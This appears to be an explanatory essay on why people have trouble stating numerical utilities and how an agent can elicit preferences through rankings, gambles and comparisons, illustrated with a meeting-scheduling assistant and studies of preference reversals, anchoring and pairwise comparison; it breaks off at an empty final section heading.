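# Why people struggle to state numerical utilities, and how an agent can elicit preferences in words and rankings

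## What a utility number claims

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions or offering choices. Anyone who acts for someone else depends on it, and so does software that books, buys or filters for a user. In decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, the standard way to record what a person wants is a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, higher for better. People rarely talk in such numbers, so one proposal for software agents is that the user states preferences in rankings and ordinary words while the agent keeps the numbers internally.

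Suppose an assistant has to arrange a meeting for its user on one of five weekdays. It could ask her to score each day from 0 to 100, to rank the days, or to say which days would do, which she might answer with "Wednesday or Thursday". Her scores would contain a ranking and additional information. Her list of acceptable days is less detailed than a ranking in that it doesn't show which of the two she prefers, but it does separate acceptable days from unacceptable ones, which a ranking alone does not.

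### Order and distance

A person's preference relation records which options she likes at least as much as which others. If she likes Wednesday at least as much as Thursday, and vice versa, she is indifferent between them. If she likes Wednesday at least as much as Thursday but not the reverse, she prefers Wednesday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a numerical utility function exactly when the relation is complete (she can compare every pair) and transitive (if Wednesday is at least as good as Thursday and Thursday at least as good as Tuesday, then Wednesday is at least as good as Tuesday).

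Numbers of this sort are ordinal utilities, which means that only their order is meaningful. With cardinal utilities, the differences between numbers can also be compared. The table takes one set of day scores and changes their scale in two ways.

| Day | Original score | Halved, plus 10 | Squared, divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Thursday | 90 | 55 | 81 |
| Tuesday | 50 | 35 | 25 |
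| Monday | 40 | 30 | 16 |
| Friday | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Thursday–Tuesday gap ÷ Wednesday–Thursday gap | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |

All three columns have the same order, so they are equivalent as ordinal utilities. Only the first two are equivalent as cardinal utilities. In both, the drop from Thursday to Tuesday is four times the drop from Wednesday to Thursday, but squaring changes that ratio to about three in the last column. Only the zero point and unit of a cardinal utility are free choices. Changing them gives *u′ = a·u + b*, with *a* positive, which preserves every ratio of differences because *b* cancels in each difference and *a* cancels in the ratio.

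Temperature works the same way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale. "Twice as good" is also meaningless for the days, because Wednesday's score is double Tuesday's in the first column but about 1.7 times Tuesday's in the second.

### Getting the distances out of choices

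For some decades, economists doubted that the distances between utility numbers meant anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure cardinal utility, understood as pleasure, and that social scientists should use only ordinal comparisons. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. But Frank Ramsey had already noticed in 1926 that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of their preferences, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944.

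Their result, in plain words, is that consistent choices among gambles fix a utility function up to its zero point and unit. "Fix" means that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed. "Consistent" means that her preferences, over gambles as well as sure things, are complete and transitive and also meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that if Thursday lies between Wednesday and Friday, some chance of Wednesday against Friday is exactly as good as Thursday. Independence requires that if Wednesday is at least as good as Thursday, then a 30 percent chance of Wednesday is at least as good as a 30 percent chance of Thursday, provided that the other 70 percent brings the same thing in both cases. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists one more condition, that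 only the final chances matter and not the number of draws that produce them. The encyclopedia treats this as a technical assumption.)

The standard gamble turns the theorem into a procedure. The assistant first sets the ends of the scale: Wednesday, her best day, at 100 and Friday, her worst, at 0. To place Thursday, it offers her a choice between Thursday for certain and a draw that gives Wednesday with a 50 percent chance and Friday otherwise. She takes Thursday. The assistant raises the chance of Wednesday to 80 percent and she still takes Thursday. At 95 percent she prefers the draw, and at 90 percent she finds the two equally good. Thursday therefore has the utility of that draw:

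0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Two more searches, for Tuesday and Monday, complete the scale. The textbook chapter *Utilities* describes the same search for a reader named Alice. It starts at 50 percent and stops at 75, which puts her middle option at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 8. Similarly, setting Wednesday at 60 and Friday at 10 puts Thursday at 55, as in the second column of scores.

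The anchors need not be the best and worst options. With Friday at 0 and Thursday at 1, the same 90 percent answer puts Wednesday at 1/0.9, or about 1.11. *categorial preferences and utility functions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the natural form of a utility is how many times better one option is than another, relative to a third. Its example is a chocolate cake 1.25 times as good as ice cream, relative to going hungry. In the same form, Wednesday is about 1.11 times as good as Thursday, relative to Friday, and this ratio is undefined without a third option to set the zero.

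The user never stated a utility. She chose between options until she had no preference, and the assistant did the arithmetic. On this account, cardinal numbers are derived from comparisons, and people don't need to be able to report them. She would have no answer to "how much is Thursday worth to you?", but that is no evidence that she lacks a utility function. Similarly, someone who can't give the length of her pencil in inches can still see that it is shorter than her hand.

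The procedure is demanding for her, though. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012), a paper on how much users value different software interfaces, finds that yes/no questions about gambles are easier for people to answer, but that people have difficulty comparing a lottery over interfaces with a fixed outcome when the probabilities are precise. Answers to standard gambles also have their own biases.

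Scholars also disagree about what the resulting number measures. The user answered questions about gambles, but a confirmed Thursday meeting involves no gamble. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". If the user dislikes risk itself, she will demand a high chance of Wednesday before she gives up a safe Thursday, and the 90 will then reflect her caution as well as her liking for Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, treats the lotteries as a way of measuring how strongly a person prefers one sure option to another, and mentions that Alt built a cardinal scale without lotteries in 1936. It is probably safest for an assistant to treat gamble-based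 utilities as suited to decisions under risk and as only a proxy for strength of preference elsewhere.

### When a ranking is enough

If the assistant only has to pick the best free day, it can go down the ranking until it reaches a day with an opening. It doesn't need to know how far apart the utilities are. Every column of the table gives the same answer, so whether the user gives Thursday 90 or 81 makes no difference.

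When outcomes are uncertain, scores that rank the five days identically can lead to different decisions. Suppose the assistant can book Tuesday now or hold out for Wednesday, with a 40 percent chance of getting it and only Friday left if it fails. On the original scores, Tuesday is worth 50 and holding out is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the assistant should book Tuesday. The halved scores lead to the same decision, at 35 against 30, but the squared scores reverse it, at 25 against 40. In the encyclopedia's example, an even chance of 2 or 4 has a higher expected utility than an even chance of 0 or 5, but relabeling the 5 as a 10, which ordinal utility permits, reverses the order.

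Ranking also works less well when options differ in several respects. Five days, eight starting hours and three places make 120 possible meetings. A complete ranking would still settle the choice, but no user is going to supply one. An assistant that asks about days and hours separately might learn that a user prefers Wednesday to Thursday and ten o'clock to eight, but it still cannot tell whether she would rather meet on Wednesday at eight or Thursday at ten. For that, it needs to know how strong each preference is on a common scale.

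In the remaining case, several decisions compete for one resource, such as two meetings that both go best on Wednesday when only one hour is free that day. Which one should move depends on how much each would lose. If the meetings belong to different people, even cardinal utilities cannot determine this, because each person's zero point and unit are arbitrary. In the encyclopedia's example, two travellers give identical answers to every gamble, but one loves the top destination and the other finds it merely the least bad option.

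### Four premises

The argument that users should state preferences in words while agents keep numbers has four premises. A symbolic statement here means a preference expressed with named options and words such as "or", "not", "if" and "rather than", without a score.

1. The numbers that people state for their preferences are unreliable.
2. The comparisons that people make are more reliable.
3. Symbolic statements are understood: what the user means by "Wednesday or Thursday" is what the agent takes her to mean.
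4. An agent can compute well from comparisons and symbolic statements.

Each can fail separately. If comparisons turned out as erratic as scores, for example, switching to them would cost information and gain nothing.

Researchers who build elicitation systems often start from the premise that scores are unreliable. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) calls numbers "an unnatural way to express preferences", gives the example "I like this film 0.4 much", and adds that the values may shift with the user's mood, which may depend on the weather. It cites earlier work for these points and, because of them, asks users only for comparisons. Its model allows for errors in the comparisons too, by adding random noise to each utility before the user compares them. As a result, two options with nearly equal utilities will often come out in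 the wrong order, but two that are far apart seldom will.

*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) makes the most general recent case for symbols as the common language. Self-driving cars that track everything at a crossing may not need a traffic light, but a pedestrian still does, because pedestrians cannot inspect the cars' models of the traffic. Sun argues that because people have limited memory and attention, symbols will increasingly serve as the interface between them and capable machines, and that these symbols need not mirror what the machine computes inside. This is very close to the division of labour proposed for the meeting assistant. The paper's argument has no measurements behind it and is mostly about specifications, verification and regulation. It also contains a warning for the premise about computation, because no amount of reasoning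 can recover the difference between two situations once an abstraction merges them, as "Wednesday or Thursday" merges two days.

### Cannot report, or do not have

People might struggle to state numerical utilities because they have them but cannot report them well (the weak claim), or because they have no such numbers (the strong claim).

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* builds the weak claim into its model. It assumes the user has true utility values that she "cannot directly access" but uses indirectly when she compares two options. The agent then has to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy evidence, which is difficult but makes sense.

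One version of the strong claim is that nobody has a number like 90 stored in her head next to "Thursday", which is true and harmless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about degrees of belief, and holds that all numerical representation, whether of length or utility, rests on facts that are not themselves numerical. For utility, those facts are patterns of preference. The damaging version of the claim is that people lack these patterns.

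People's preferences are sometimes inconsistent with expected utility. The best-known example comes from Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, which we can do because the zero point is arbitrary, the first preference implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and the second implies the opposite. No utility function fits both preferences, so someone who holds them has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to report.

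Gaps in a user's preferences cause a similar problem. She may judge neither of two options better and yet not find them equally good. This is incomparability rather than indifference, and it violates completeness. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in this. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that she could fill the gaps without violating the other conditions. Many different utility functions then fit what she has said, and an agent that stores just one of them has made up preferences she never expressed.

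So the proposal needs only the weak claim, and the damaging version of the strong claim counts against it. If there is no pattern for the internal numbers to represent, the agent can still use them to record whatever ranking the user has, but it has made up the differences between the numbers. How often this happens surely depends on the choice. The encyclopedia suggests that completeness is doubtful when someone has to weigh two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty, and much more plausible when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are. Five weekdays for one meeting are very similar options, so completeness is plausible there too.

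## Why stated utilities are unreliable

A user may be unable to state her utilities for the five weekdays, even if her choices among gambles would determine them. Chu and Halpern's 1999 paper on computer networks, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery*, introduces decision theory with an example in which Alice sends her assistant Cindy to wait for Bob. Alice could tell Cindy her utility function and let Cindy judge how long to stay, but Chu and Halpern doubt that people can supply such a function. A user may be willing to call an outcome "good", "fair" or "bad", but not to assign it a utility of 20.7.

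People who refuse to give a utility as precise as 20.7 may just be unwilling to claim that much precision. But psychologists and economists have also tested whether the numbers people do give stay the same when nothing relevant to their preferences changes. In most of these experiments, people gave prices or probabilities instead of scores out of 100. Expected utility theory specifies exactly how prices and probabilities must fit with choices, so inconsistencies are easy to detect.

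### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with long shots of nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Someone who values the safe bet more should both choose it and put a higher price on it.

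In the largest experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually asked more for the long shot they had turned down. Of the 173, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. Participants rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet. Two further experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes.

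| Students analysed | Price they named | Safe bet chosen: long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen: safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The 173 students also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not.

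Random slips don't explain the reversals either. Suppose that each student has one true favourite in each pair of bets and sometimes reports the wrong one, both when choosing and when pricing. If the true favourites divide evenly between safe bets and long shots, slips should produce the two kinds of reversal equally often. In the largest experiment, one kind made up 42.5 percent of all responses and the other 3.1 percent. Assuming an uneven division doesn't make the model fit. If *p* is the share of true favourites that are safe bets, then under the slips model the observed frequencies determine *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25. The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32.

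Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else, usually by too little. A safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, while a long shot needs a lot. In the largest experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare each feature of one bet with the same feature of the other. One student said his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

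In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that casino patrons in Las Vegas showed the same reversals as students, including for bets with negative expected value.

These results don't show that choices are more accurate than prices. In the experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs, the students' choices depended heavily on how much each bet could lose and hardly at all on how much the long shot could win. Their prices showed the opposite pattern. Both measures left out something that matters, and Lichtenstein and Slovic warn against inferring utilities from either. They also report from earlier work that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on a bet's probabilities. Ratings are numbers too, so the difficulty may lie more in translating value into dollars than in using numbers.

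### Asking for a probability and asking for an amount

The standard gamble avoids prices, but it is only one of several methods that ought to agree. When a sure outcome *S* is exactly as good as a gamble between a better outcome *G* and a worse outcome *L*, with *p* the chance of *G*, expected utility requires

*U*(*S*) = *p* × *U*(*G*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*L*)

An interviewer can set any three of *S*, *p*, *G* and *L* and ask for the fourth. The interviewer asks for the probability *p* in the standard gamble, and for the sure amount *S* in its most common alternative, the certainty equivalence method. Both methods should recover the same utility function.

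Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, grouped utility curves from five earlier studies by the question used to elicit them. Some questions asked for the sure amount that would be as good as a gamble, and others asked for the probability that would make a gamble as good as a sure amount. For outcomes below a target level, 16 of the 17 curves from sure amounts implied risk seeking, whereas 9 of the 11 curves from probabilities implied risk aversion. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies had different participants.

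The three researchers then ran their own experiments. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, report five things that shift the result:

- whether the interviewer asks for a sure amount or a probability, with sure amounts generally producing more risk seeking
- which probabilities and outcomes appear in the gambles
- whether gains and losses appear together or separately
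- whether the person takes on a risk or passes it to someone else
- how the interviewer words the situation

They conclude that it is difficult to speak of *the* utility function of a given person.

A stricter test is to ask the same person two questions whose answers should agree. Suppose someone says that a sure $40 is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the interviewer later asks what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $40, she must answer 50 percent to be consistent, whatever her attitude to risk. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran four such experiments, with gains and losses and in both orders, and found serious inconsistencies in all four. They showed that random error can bias a utility function, but not in the pattern they observed.

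Their preferred explanation is that the reference point shifts, which is the outcome from which a person counts gains and losses. When the interviewer fixes a sure $40 and varies the odds of winning the gamble, the person starts to treat the $40 as already hers. She then sees the gamble as a chance to gain $60 or lose $40, and because people weigh losses more heavily than gains, she demands better odds.

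Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested this idea with 136 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half chose repeatedly between a fixed gamble and a changing sure amount, and the other half between a fixed sure amount and a changing gamble. The options had neutral labels, and each student was paid for one randomly selected choice. Students who faced a fixed sure amount were three to four times as likely to show risk aversion as the others, and the gap also appeared in a second study of 76 people who did both tasks. Every question was a choice between two options, so the bias can affect the utilities an agent infers from choices, even if the user never states a number.

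The effect on the meeting scores can be worked out with the model that Sprenger used. In that model, an outcome has its own value plus the gain, or minus a multiple of the loss, relative to the reference point. Suppose that Tuesday is worth 50 to the user, on the scale with Wednesday at 100 and Friday at 0, and that losses count twice as much as gains. The assistant fixes Tuesday and varies the chance *q* of Wednesday. Winning is worth 100 + 50 and losing is worth 0 − 2 × 50, so she is indifferent when

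150*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 50

which gives *q* = 0.6. The assistant records 60 for Tuesday instead of 50. If it can then book Tuesday or hold out for a 55 percent chance of Wednesday, with Friday as the fallback, it will book Tuesday, although holding out is worth 55 to her and Tuesday only 50. (This counts the fear of loss as an artefact of the question. If she would feel the same fear while waiting to hear about Wednesday, 60 may be the better number for this decision.)

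Even the starting point of the search can affect the answer. *Bias in Utility Assessments*, an experiment that used both methods, found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the probabilities in the gamble, and that showing people explicit anchors also changed the bias. An assistant that always starts with a 50 percent chance is giving its user an anchor.

### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

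*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that an irrelevant number can affect how much people say they would pay for something. The experiment showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of chocolates. The students each turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then named the most they would pay. Students with digits above the median named prices 57 to 107 percent higher than the other students did, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest digits offered about $16.

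The order of the prices stayed sensible. Nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The paper's title refers to this combination of coherent relative valuations and a partly arbitrary general level. The paper reports six experiments, some on simple experiences such as listening to an unpleasant noise, and concludes that the effect doesn't shrink as people gain experience with a good and isn't limited to cash prices.

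The size of the effect is disputed. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. It would therefore be rash to expect a random number to double a user's valuations. But if an early number has some influence, an assistant will have trouble noticing it. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a first decision "imprints" them, and largely fixed afterward. A user who scores Monday too high because of something she has just read may then score the other days consistently relative to it. Her scores will pass checks for internal consistency, and may even come out the same next week.

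### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

Numbers can also be unreliable when several people use them to express what looks like the same judgement. Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein studied punitive damages in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). American juries can award these damages to punish a defendant, in addition to compensating the victim. The study's 899 participants, all eligible for jury service in Texas, read short descriptions of personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, and some rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. Others set an award in dollars.

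People largely agreed about which cases were outrageous and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries. Kahneman and his colleagues attribute this to the scale. A rating from 0 to 6 has a labelled top, but a dollar scale has no upper limit, so two jurors who agree that the punishment should be "severe" can award $100,000 and $10 million.

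Part of the contrast arises because a seven-point scale limits how far apart people's ratings can be. But the ratings also differed from case to case, and in much the same way for different people, which would not happen if the limited range were the only reason their ratings were close.

This matters mainly when an assistant deals with more than one person. If two colleagues both rate a Friday meeting as very inconvenient, their ratings may well reflect similar opinions. But if one would pay $20 to avoid it and the other $200, the assistant can't tell whether the second dislikes the meeting more, has more money, or has a different sense of what a large amount is.

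### Doubt about one's own valuation

People sometimes know that the numbers they give are unreliable. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants what sure amount a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true worth to them was close to that amount. Many were unsure, and the less certain participants were, the less their valuations responded to the lottery's probabilities, so they tended to overvalue unlikely prizes and undervalue likely ones. Enke and Graeber propose that people who doubt their own assessment pull it towards an intermediate default.

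In its simplest form, the stated number is a weighted average:

stated = *w* × true + (1 − *w*) × default

Here *w* is between 0 and 1 and falls as doubt rises. If the user is equally unsure about every day, this does no harm, because every gap between her scores shrinks by the same factor, which changes only the zero point and unit. With a default of 50 and *w* at 0.6, her scores of 100, 90 and 50 for Wednesday, Thursday and Tuesday become 80, 74 and 50. But doubt usually varies between options. If she knows her Thursdays well (*w* = 0.9) and is unsure about Wednesdays (*w* = 0.6), she will report 86 for Thursday and 80 for Wednesday, reversing her real order. An assistant that asked how sure she was could at least learn that the 80 is less reliable.

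Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) went further by removing the risk. People valued sets of boxes, each of which paid the average value of its boxes for certain, and they made mistakes similar to the usual ones with lotteries. On this view, much of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty with the arithmetic. In a later comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues object that many participants misunderstood the riskless task. Enke and Graeber's result doesn't depend on who is right.

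### Three explanations

These experiments may show that people have no number in mind until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question makes prominent. Another explanation is that people have a number but report it with random error. A third is that they have a stable judgement but no agreed unit for expressing it.

| Explanation | Results in favour | Results against |
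|---|---|---|
| People construct the number when asked | Irrelevant digits shift prices; prices and choices depend on different features of the same bet | Prices still follow quality; a later test found the digits had little effect |
| The number exists, but people read it out with noise | People report doubt, and their valuations drift towards the middle as doubt grows | Reversals run mostly in one direction; random error can't produce the gap between probability and amount questions |
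| The judgement is stable, but the scale has no agreed unit | People agree on outrage and disagree on dollars | One person, pricing two bets in the same dollars, reverses their order |

The missing unit is the least worrying of these for an assistant with a single user. If she applies one private unit consistently, her scores are as good as anyone's, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. A missing unit also fits the experiment with the social security digits fairly well, since the digits could have set each student's starting price level without changing their relative judgements. But it can't explain preference reversals, because changing the unit only changes the size of the gap between two bets' scores, not which bet scores higher.

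Pure noise also has trouble explaining reversals, as the calculation with *p*(1 − *p*) showed. The noise explanation is more plausible if doubt pulls answers towards a default, because the errors are then systematic. Noise may also be only part of the cause. *Preference reversals* (2015) attributes the reversals to a combination of the response mode and randomness in choice.

The remaining explanation, construction, fits the reversals best because it allows pricing and choosing to be different procedures that weigh a bet's features differently. The evidence doesn't support its extreme form, in which people make up their values entirely. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the researchers who used the social security digits, says that valuations have "a large arbitrary component", so part of a valuation may not be arbitrary. People who priced the better wine above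 the ordinary one were relying on something that existed before they were asked.

The explanations also call for different remedies. Averaging repeated answers reduces noise, and labelling the ends of a scale gives the numbers a unit. Neither helps much if the form of the question determines what the user pays attention to. In that case, the assistant should ask in more than one form and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that it doesn't know the user's utility.

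### How much help improves the numbers

A decision analyst could reply that these experiments mostly tested unprepared people. People might do much better with training, consistency checks and a familiar unit such as money.

Some evidence suggests that training reduces reversals. In the smallest of the three experiments on bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic instructed 14 students individually, explained why honest pricing was in their interest, gave them up to 12 practice rounds and let them reconsider every choice and price twice. The students then played the bets for money. The reversal rate after choosing the safe bet was 56 percent, compared with 83 percent in the largest experiment, but 11 of the 14 students still made at least one reversal. How much the training helped is uncertain because the group was small and the real stakes may also have reduced reversals.

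Consistency checks had more effect. The experimenter interviewed those 11 students and pointed out the conflict in their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after he showed them how he could exploit the conflict. If a student prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4 but prefers the safe bet, the experimenter can sell him the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for $4. The student has then lost $3 and owns neither bet, and the cycle can repeat. Two students refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. The interviews became more and more directive, so some of the nine who changed an answer may only have wanted to please the experimenter. Such a check also makes answers agree without showing which of them was right.

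Money works poorly as a unit for stating utilities, even though it is familiar. The casino patrons presumably knew both money and gambling, but they still reversed their preferences. The Texas participants also disagreed on the dollar scale. A short rating scale with labelled ends seems better.

Direct scores can be fairly steady, too. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* had people assess air pollution policies that differed in cost, illness and deaths, and found their direct assessments of outcomes "quite reliable and stable" over two weeks. This is good evidence that stated numbers are not mere noise, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, since an early anchor could also keep answers the same.

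Chu and Halpern offer a different defence. They argue that the numbers often needn't be very accurate. They expect that small errors in the utilities will leave most decisions unchanged, and that where an error does change the decision, the two options will have been nearly equal. In the Tuesday example, an error of 10 points led the assistant to the wrong choice, but the regret, meaning the utility lost by not taking the better option, was only 5 points. The defence fails for large errors. If the user had scored Tuesday at 80 instead of 50, the assistant would have booked it instead of taking a 75 percent chance of Wednesday, and the regret would have been 25 points.

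The evidence therefore supports the claim that people cannot state numerical utilities reliably without help, but not the stronger claim that they cannot state them at all. People's numbers usually put things in a sensible order, their ratings can agree with other people's and hold steady for weeks, and most of the students who saw a contradiction in their answers were able to remove it. The evidence of unreliability is clearest for prices and for the probabilities in a standard gamble, and more indirect for scores out of 100. None of these experiments shows that a user who ranks the days will do better than one who scores them.

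## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested scoring and comparison on the same items in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for small payments. The researchers randomly assigned each task's 100 participants to score the items or compare them in pairs. Scorers typed a number for every item, such as the distance in miles between San Francisco and Austin. The others saw two items at a time and picked the one with the larger number, such as the pair of cities that lie farther apart.

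The researchers then turned the scores into choices. If a scorer put one pair of cities at 1,500 miles and the next at 900, that counted as choosing the first pair. A tie counted as half an error. For the five tasks with right answers, the error is the share of wrong choices. The taglines and the search results had no right answers, so their "error" is the share of choices on which people disagreed.

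| Task (number of items) | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities (16) | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles (25) | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes (10) | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph (8) | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs (10) | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
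| Relevance of search results (20) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines for a product (10) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People who compared items were faster and more accurate on every task than people who scored them. But they probably gave about half as many answers, since both groups saw the same items and each comparison covers two. On that assumption, people spent about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per score on the photographs, and about 50 seconds per comparison and 34 per score on the taglines. The time saved came mostly from answering fewer questions. An assistant that asked someone to compare every pair of five weekdays would lose that saving, because it would need ten answers instead of the five needed to score each day.

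The error figures also changed after 2014. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) and its journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2016), report different figures for the same seven tasks. The scorers' error on distances is 20 percent instead of 46, and the taglines now slightly favour scoring, with 42 percent error against 44 for comparing. Averaged over the seven tasks, the advantage of comparing shrinks from about 10 percentage points to about 4. Comparing is still clearly better for circles (6 percent error against 17) and piano notes (20 against 29). On distances, the gap is 3 points, which could easily be chance with only 400 answers (eight comparisons from each of 50 people). The later figures are presumably corrections, so the 46 percent is best left out of any argument for comparisons.

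### Why scoring should have won

Sorting a user's scores for the five days gives a ranking from which no one can recover the scores. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about what the data describe. An estimate based only on the ranking should therefore never beat the best estimate based on the scores.

This argument assumes that sorting someone's scores gives the same order, with the same mistakes, as asking her to compare the items. The experiments suggest that it often doesn't. Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. For example, someone can see which of two circles is bigger without estimating what fraction of its box each one fills. The preference reversals with bets support the same conclusion.

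Ordering two days by their scores also combines the errors in both scores. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 20 points, the error in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 28. A direct comparison with an error of 25 would thus put the days in the right order more often than their scores would, even though it is noisier than a single score. The journal version claims from the experiments only that the noise in a comparison is less than √2 times the noise in a score.

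It is less clear how far this applies to preferences. A user who says she prefers Wednesday isn't estimating a fact that someone could look up. Only the taglines and the search results resemble her situation, and the gaps for those were small in both tables. Disagreement is also a poor measure of error for such questions, because two people who like different taglines may both be reporting their taste accurately.

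### Two models of a wavering choice

If people make mistakes when they compare options, the pattern of their mistakes can reveal how far apart the options are in value. In both standard models, every option has a hidden number *w*, and a person's choice depends on the difference between two options' numbers plus random error.

Louis Thurstone's model, from 1927, gives the error a normal, bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The chance that the user picks Wednesday over Thursday is

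P(Wednesday over Thursday) = Φ((*w*<sub>Wed</sub> − *w*<sub>Thu</sub>) / *σ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With Wednesday at 100, Thursday at 90 and *σ* at 20, the chance is Φ(0.5), or 69 percent.

The Bradley-Terry model, also known as Bradley-Terry-Luce, replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(Wednesday over Thursday) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*<sub>Wed</sub> − *w*<sub>Thu</sub>)/*σ*</sup>)

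The same numbers give 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.5</sup>), or 62 percent. The result is lower because *σ* is a scale factor here, and the errors it implies are about 1.8 times as spread out as Thurstone's.

| Pair | Gap in utility | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday over Thursday | 10 | 69% | 62% |
| Thursday over Tuesday | 40 | 98% | 88% |
| Wednesday over Tuesday | 50 | 99% | 92% |

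An agent can use either model to infer how far apart two options are from how often the user picks each one. If she picked Wednesday over Thursday on 69 of 100 occasions, then on Thurstone's model the gap between them is half of *σ*. Some critics dispute inferring distance from inconsistent choices in this way. If she always picked the same day, her answers would give only the order.

Large gaps are hard to measure with repeated comparisons. Under Thurstone's model, a user whose gap between Wednesday and Tuesday is 50 has an 88 percent chance of picking Wednesday all 20 times out of 20. If the gap were 80, she would almost certainly do the same. The agent therefore can't tell from 20 identical answers which gap she has, but it might be able to from two scores.

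### How quiet a comparison has to be

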